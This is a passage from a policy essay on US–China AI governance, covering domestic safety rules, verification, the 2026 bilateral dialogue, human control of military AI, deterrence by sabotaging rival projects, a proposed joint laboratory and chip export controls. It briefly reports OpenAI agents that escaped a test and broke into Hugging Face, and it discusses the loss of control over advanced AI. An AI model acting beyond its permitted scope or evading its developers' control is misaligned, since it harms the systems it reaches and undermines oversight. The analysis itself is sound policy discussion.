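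In the podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than an international framework. Kokotajlo has moved in the same direction. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that domestic politics might drive AI policy more than rivalry does, and Kokotajlo now thinks he conceded too much by assuming that America would regulate only if China did. He would have America regulate its own companies first, perhaps by requiring them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. If China raced ahead recklessly, America could then propose a deal.

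That would be a unilateral restriction, at least at first. He expects America to lose little of its lead, because Chinese companies copy so much American work. He also describes these ideas as tentative. But a government would need the same inspectors, records and legal powers to convince a rival as it needs for domestic rules.

### Which kinds of trust remain

Checking could replace much of the trust that an agreement would otherwise need. If inspectors knew where nearly all the chips were and could monitor the large data centres, neither side would have to take the other's word about large training runs. Each side would still have to trust the other about some things, especially research, small projects and whatever the military insisted on keeping closed. A democracy could reasonably accept that risk if the hidden projects were years behind, but it should worry if a new algorithm let them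 catch up.

Whether each side must trust the other with the technology depends on the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, neither side would have a superintelligence, so neither would need to trust the other with one as long as the halt held. Under Plan A, both would have increasingly powerful AI. The plan relies on a balance of power, in which several countries have similar systems and none can dominate the others, but this would not in itself remove their distrust.

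Monitoring helps least with whether each side can trust the other to build AI safely. Monitors can confirm that a developer ran the agreed safety test on the agreed model, but not that the test was adequate. Even two friendly democracies with full access to each other's laboratories could both approve a system that neither could control.

Friedman denies that any of this is trustless, Alexander's word for a deal that would work even if each side tried its hardest to cheat. He says the parties would have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, the rules for classifying activity, the standards of evidence and whoever settles disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

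Checking an agreement still requires trust, but mostly not in a dictator's good character. Each side can take the equipment apart, train its own inspectors and compare declarations with sales records. Engineers in Beijing and Washington can test the same device and argue about the result.

Neither government can test whether the other will still want the agreement in ten years. Friedman points out that leaders, technology and relative power will all change, and that verification can't establish why either state should stay. Either state could leave under a new leader, as America left the Iran deal. Monitors would make it much harder to break the agreement secretly, but they couldn't stop a state from withdrawing openly.

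## What do today's AI rules and pacts assume about the rival?

No government has accepted inspections like those in the MIRI draft or Plan A. The measures that exist in early December 2026 are much smaller, and most rely very little on a rival's good character. Some are rules a country sets for its own companies, and these need no promise from anyone abroad. The United States and China have also started a dialogue and reached a few loose understandings. Other arrangements, some real and some only proposed, rely on threats, shared gains or keeping chips from the rival.

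### Does distrust of China count against rules at home?

In February 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. That year Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice", because it means giving up safety rules to win.

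A rule that binds only American companies is a unilateral restriction, so China's character is relevant. If the rule let China win, the harm would depend on what China did with its victory. But anyone who opposes the rule on these grounds first has to show that it would slow American companies enough to matter.

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2025) looks mainly at measures like California's SB 53, which was already law, and New York's RAISE Act, which has since become law. They require the biggest AI companies to publish safety policies, refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass deaths, and tell the government if they could.

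Two non-profits already run similar tests, on budgets that Alexander put at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, since companies pay higher salaries. The next leading model would probably cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the real cost to about 1%. He added another 1% for what campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.

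At the time, America had about ten times as much computing power as China. With 2% less of it for training, America could build a model 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage amounted to a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, losing 2% shortens it by three to six days.

He also thinks safety rules might help America in the race. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their model weights, and well-guarded weights are harder for Chinese spies to steal.

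The writer Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of this but not with the conclusion. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, he says that safety work can't be kept separate from everything else a company does. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees work in its legal department, but he thinks the department slows the business by far more than 2.5%. He also expects rules to multiply, and wonders whether brilliant 22-year-olds will want to work where there is a lot of compliance.

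Krishnan's comparison with Facebook's lawyers doesn't measure the cost, and he concedes that Facebook presumably finds the lawyers worth having. But he's right that a testing budget leaves out most of the cost of waiting for the results. If the true cost were ten times Alexander's figure, the same conversion would give a delay of five to ten weeks, which would be more serious because the best Chinese models are only months behind.

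Krishnan and Alexander also disagree about China's plans. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders don't believe in superintelligence and are content to follow a year or two behind while they put AI into factories, robots and drones. Krishnan replies that the Chinese government can redirect huge sums quickly if it changes its mind, and that the head of DeepSeek already believes in superintelligence. He lists five things nobody knows, including how fast AI will improve and how hard it will be to control. Four possibilities for each make 1,024 possible futures, and he thinks Alexander's argument works in only some of them. If AI turns out to be useful but ordinary, he thinks an America that lost the race would end up like Europe, which he considers bearable, but the loss would be permanent if AI became godlike.

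Krishnan concludes that people should argue about particular rules instead of being for or against safety. Alexander would probably agree, and his own example of a harmful rule is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination. That burden falls on thousands of small users, and China is strongest at using AI widely.

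The earlier comparison between racing and a ban also gives a rough test for a domestic rule. Suppose again that a race carries a 10% risk of disaster and that America has a 70% chance of winning. If enmity is 0.5, a rule that lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point is worth having if it cuts the risk of disaster by more than about half a point. At full enmity, it has to cut the risk by about 1.3 points. Distrust of China therefore does count against domestic rules, because a rule must reduce the risk more when the rival is worse. But even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as disaster should accept a rule that makes AI noticeably safer and slows America by only a few days.

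Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that dropping the rules would fail even as a way to beat a rival. He says the strategy depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that the extra speed makes the country safer.

His evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. That gap is in test scores, so it doesn't show how far apart the countries are in time, and it can support either side. If leads disappear quickly, a country gains little by hurrying, but it can also lose its lead quickly by being careful. He also says that companies find clear rules helpful and that investors prefer certainty. As he notes, much of the research on how rules affect competitiveness is about environmental regulation, where one review found small effects.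 A few months' delay may matter more in AI than in making cars.

Abiri's case is strongest on the third assumption. A company working without safety rules may release a model that helps people design bioweapons or spread propaganda, and hostile governments can use that model too. The worse America thinks China is, the more it should worry about American companies leaving powerful systems poorly guarded. But American rules can't stop a Chinese company from releasing something just as dangerous, so they remove only part of the threat.

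None of these estimates covers a ban. In November 2026, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence. If such a law bound only American companies, the cost would be far above 2%, and China's intentions would matter a great deal.

The Trump administration has accepted much milder measures. In early December it met the six companies that signed a voluntary accord in September: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia. They promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). They will also publish a timetable for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. These are promises rather than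 laws, but the administration accepted them even though it insists on beating China, so it evidently doesn't think every precaution helps the other side.

China regulates its own companies too. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public an AI system capable of influencing opinion has had to submit it for a security assessment and register its algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Much of this is censorship, because the rules forbid content that threatens the state or the Communist Party's version of socialism. The rules also mostly don't cover systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public, which is where a loss of control might begin. They are therefore weak evidence that China would build superintelligence safely, but they do take up Chinese companies' time and money, and Beijing imposed them without waiting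 for Washington to do the same. Someone who thinks regulation makes a country lose the AI race could answer that China is behind, though its shortage of chips is a likelier reason.

### What have the two governments agreed?

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). They held the first session in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the same time.

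After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

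The attack on Hugging Face in July shows how such a channel could be used. If the same OpenAI agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American military attack and prepared to retaliate. An American official could have called to say that a company had lost control of a test, and sent the technical details Chinese engineers needed to recognise and block the agents.

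This would be useful even between enemies, because neither wants to start a war by mistake. A dishonest government could abuse it by attacking on purpose and then calling to report an accident. Since an honest government would make the same call, the call alone is weak evidence that the attack was an accident. But the recipient can test the technical details, and if they help stop the attack, they are useful whoever sent them. The main danger is that officials relax after a reassuring message, so they should keep defending their networks while they talk.

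In mid-November the channel was still not operating, and senior officials were contacting each other directly instead, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA (2026), the US government's international broadcaster. In a speech, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads for the American side, also said he expected the two countries to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

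Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI in general. Later in the interview Bessent described a narrower agreement, that no *major* military operation should begin without a human. This might cover only the decision to start a campaign, while the first version would cover a gun that shoots down incoming drones by itself.

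According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so people outside the room have only Bessent's word for it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, says that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no military limits. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement Bessent describes covers many more weapons.

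| Measure | Is it binding? | Does anyone check it? | Is it operating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies' accord | No, it is a pledge | Auditors, once the companies hire them | The first deadlines fall at the end of December |
| US–China dialogue | No | There is little to check | Yes, since September |
| Incident channel | Neither side has published a duty to report | No | Not by mid-November |
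| Humans in military decisions | There is no written text | Neither side has said how it would | Unknown |

If China's leaders are as untrustworthy as their critics fear, they could break the Shenzhen understanding with little risk, because from outside, an attack ordered by an officer looks the same as one ordered by a program. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, or how much human involvement is enough.

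Even a bad ruler has a selfish reason to comply when the rules cover nuclear weapons, since a dictator hardly wants a machine that can start a nuclear war without him. The temptation to cheat is stronger in ordinary fighting, where speed wins battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever it recommends. An officer who approves 500 targets in an hour has about seven seconds for each one, and both governments could still say that a human was involved.

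American officers will feel the same pressure. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. So the understanding would be hard to keep even between two friendly countries.

Bessent sees no conflict between these deals and the race. In the CNBC interview, he called Chinese models dangerous and said America must stay ahead, but he also said human control of military operations had nothing to do with competition. He doesn't seem to trust China with the technology at all, but announcing an agreement with it was consistent with that distrust because the agreement gives China nothing it could use against America.

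It's less clear how much further Trump wants to go. After the Shenzhen summit he said he and Xi had agreed on some joint guardrails and both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At the summit he had said that America opposed any form of "globalist regulation".

The two presidents have another chance to put an agreement in writing at the G20 summit of large economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will come, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency there, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international AI safety pact in time for the next summit, in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico report, says few people know what the pact would contain and Burnham will probably begin with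 private talks. He needs both Washington and Beijing to agree, but Washington resists international rules.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival who breaks promises may still respond to threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases its policy on this idea. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI, which had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the "AI War". His involvement is a little surprising, because the paper warns America against trying to win outright.

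They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return. If one country races to build superintelligence, it could lose control of the system and endanger every other country, or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finishes, whichever outcome they expect. Since every government can see this, none should start such a project.

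The sabotage could begin quietly. Spies would find out what the project was doing, and then an employee they had bribed or blackmailed might corrupt the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail more often. If that didn't work, the rivals could openly attack the cooling systems or a nearby power station, and would use missiles only as a last resort. Burying a data centre to protect it would take years longer and cost far more, and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

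Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation needs no treaty and that the world is already close to it. But they want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that nobody mistakenly bombs one that only runs a chatbot. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. The threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to accept inspections, which could make a slower and safer path possible.

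They reject a voluntary pause because armies want the dangerous abilities it would forbid, and because nobody could check that countries were complying. They also reject a Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites could easily spot the site and China wouldn't wait for America either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI.

Deterrence of this kind can work against a rival who is neither good nor honest, as long as he wants to survive and believes the threat. A wicked dictator can meet both conditions, and his wickedness even helps in one respect, because Americans will readily believe that he would sabotage their project. But deterrence may fail if he is reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their scheme works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors, and they worry that frightened officials might accept a more than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall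 behind.

The sabotage also has to be very reliable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, sole possession of the weapon could be worth 10, while mutual restraint was worth 3 and a race 2. If successful sabotage turns a bid for monopoly back into an ordinary race, a country will hold back only if it expects the sabotage to have more than an 87.5% chance of success. The saboteurs have to find the project, get permission to attack it and then disable it. If each step has a 95% chance, all three happen about 86% of the time, which is slightly too low. If a failed bid instead leads to a war that is worth 0, any chance of successful sabotage above 70% is enough, but the country making the threat also has to be willing to risk that war.

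Critics doubt that willingness most. Goldstein and Salib (2025) say in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that it is "hotly contested" whether a country that has fallen behind could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect because a submarine crew can wait to fire until the enemy has attacked. A saboteur must strike first, at a country that may have nuclear weapons, because of what an unfinished project might become. Governments also have no agreed test for when a project becomes dangerous enough to attack.

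Secret sabotage is also hard to tell apart from bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which gives hackers good cover. But a country that blames bad luck for a sabotaged project won't be deterred from trying again, and one whose project fails by chance may blame its rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

### A laboratory that both countries own

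Goldstein and Salib would rather remove the reason for racing. They think each country is afraid because the other might get decisive AI alone, and that both would be safer if they got it at the same time.

They reject the usual kind of disarmament because AI isn't only a weapon. A country that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medicines and wealth it might bring, whereas giving up missiles frees money for schools. But AI also has an advantage over missiles, because the leader can give its rival a copy of a model at almost no cost, and the rival catches up at once.

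A simple promise to share AI models wouldn't work, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two governments jointly fund the best AI laboratory in the world. It might be formed by merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and they suggest calling it OpenSeek. It would hire the best researchers from both countries and have more computing power than anyone else. Each government would receive its own version of every model, adjusted to its politics. As long as the laboratory stayed ahead, neither government would need to fear that the other had a better model.

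Each of the two countries would also get roughly half of the chips that run the finished models, because a model is of little use to a country that can't run many copies of it. It would be very hard to persuade Washington to accept this. If America had ten times as many of these chips as China, it would have to hand over 45% of its own to make the split equal.

If China is as bad as Americans fear, this plan gives a brutal government the best AI in the world. America would have the same AI and could probably defend itself. The people China's government already rules would have no such protection, and neither would a small neighbouring country. So the plan depends less on trust that an agreement will be kept than a promise to share does, but it does almost nothing about whether China can be trusted with the technology. Someone who mainly fears a Chinese attack on America can accept that more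 easily than someone who mainly fears permanent dictatorship in China.

Secret projects are another difficulty. Every researcher at the joint laboratory would know its methods, and either government could secretly try to improve on those methods at home. The laboratory's size offers some protection. If each country has 100 units of computing power and contributes 80, the laboratory has 160 and a secret project in one country has at most 20. The secret project could overtake the laboratory only by finding a much better algorithm, which is also a weakness of the MIRI draft and Plan A.

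Goldstein and Salib hope that without a race the laboratory would spend longer on safety. That's reasonable, since neither government would fear falling behind the other. But the laboratory would still be trying to build the most powerful AI in the world, and if nobody can yet control such a system, the two countries would lose control of it together.

### Keeping chips away from the rival

Of today's AI rules and pacts, America's export controls rely least on China's goodwill. They stop American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips without a licence. Unlike a treaty, they restrict only the rival and don't need its agreement. Even if China is as bad as people fear, the controls still work as long as it can't smuggle the chips or make them itself.

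Alexander thinks chip exports to China matter far more to America's lead than safety rules do. He cites a forecast by the think tank IFP of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the government allowed large sales of good chips. A fall from ten times to twice would shorten America's lead by eight to 17 months, using the same rough conversion that puts the effect of safety rules at a few days. He complains that some people who oppose safety rules because of China also want to sell China the chips.

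The usual objection to chip controls is that they shut American companies out of an enormous market and push China to make its own chips sooner. Alexander replies that China is determined to make its own chips whatever America sells. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best chip. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, from the American think tank CSIS, later noted that none had reportedly arrived, and in November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders". This suggests Alexander is right that sales wouldn't stop China from building a chip industry. But it also fits the objection, because earlier controls may have convinced Beijing not to depend on American chips again. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are still many years behind.

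On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new limits also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign ministry called this economic coercion, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*. China has the means to retaliate because it controls most of the world's supply of rare earths, metals that high-tech industries need. Its exports of them to America were still about 75% below their earlier level despite a trade deal.

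The controls don't depend on trust, but they probably reduce what little there is. A Chinese official who reads about them in the same week as an offer to cooperate on safety may conclude that America wants safety for itself and second place for China. In the race models, that fear is one reason a laggard takes risks. The controls also give smugglers a reason to hide chips, and hidden chips would make any later agreement harder to check.

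On 15 November the United States and nine other countries announced the San Francisco Declaration, which extends this approach to allies. The others are Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the ten countries say they will act together against economic coercion and supply disruptions, try to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and protect the ports, power and networks that the AI industry depends on. They all belong to Pax Silica, a group the United States started in December 2025 to make its members less dependent on suppliers who might put pressure on them.

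China's foreign ministry objected to dividing countries "along ideological lines", but the list of members doesn't really support that complaint. Qatar and the Emirates have unelected rulers, yet America counts both as partners in protecting its most sensitive technology. Amodei wants a coalition of democracies, but the existing coalition seems to choose members for their money, their factories and their relations with Washington. The American government trusts some autocracies with advanced chips but distrusts China, which suggests that its real worry is what a powerful rival could do to America.

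The declaration's main weakness is that members must enforce it against their own businesses. Alexander names Singapore and Malaysia as the main routes for smuggled chips. Singapore has signed, but Malaysia has not. Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them, have not signed either, although both work with America on controls in other ways.

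America has also used the chips in bargaining. By the May summit it had eased some controls, including those on the H200, while China had suspended its own controls on rare earths until November, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina project. That is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can safely let China have advanced AI. The administration could reply that the H200 isn't Nvidia's best chip and that America needed the metals. But those reasons concern how much computing power is dangerous and what America gets in return, which a negotiator could argue about with any government.
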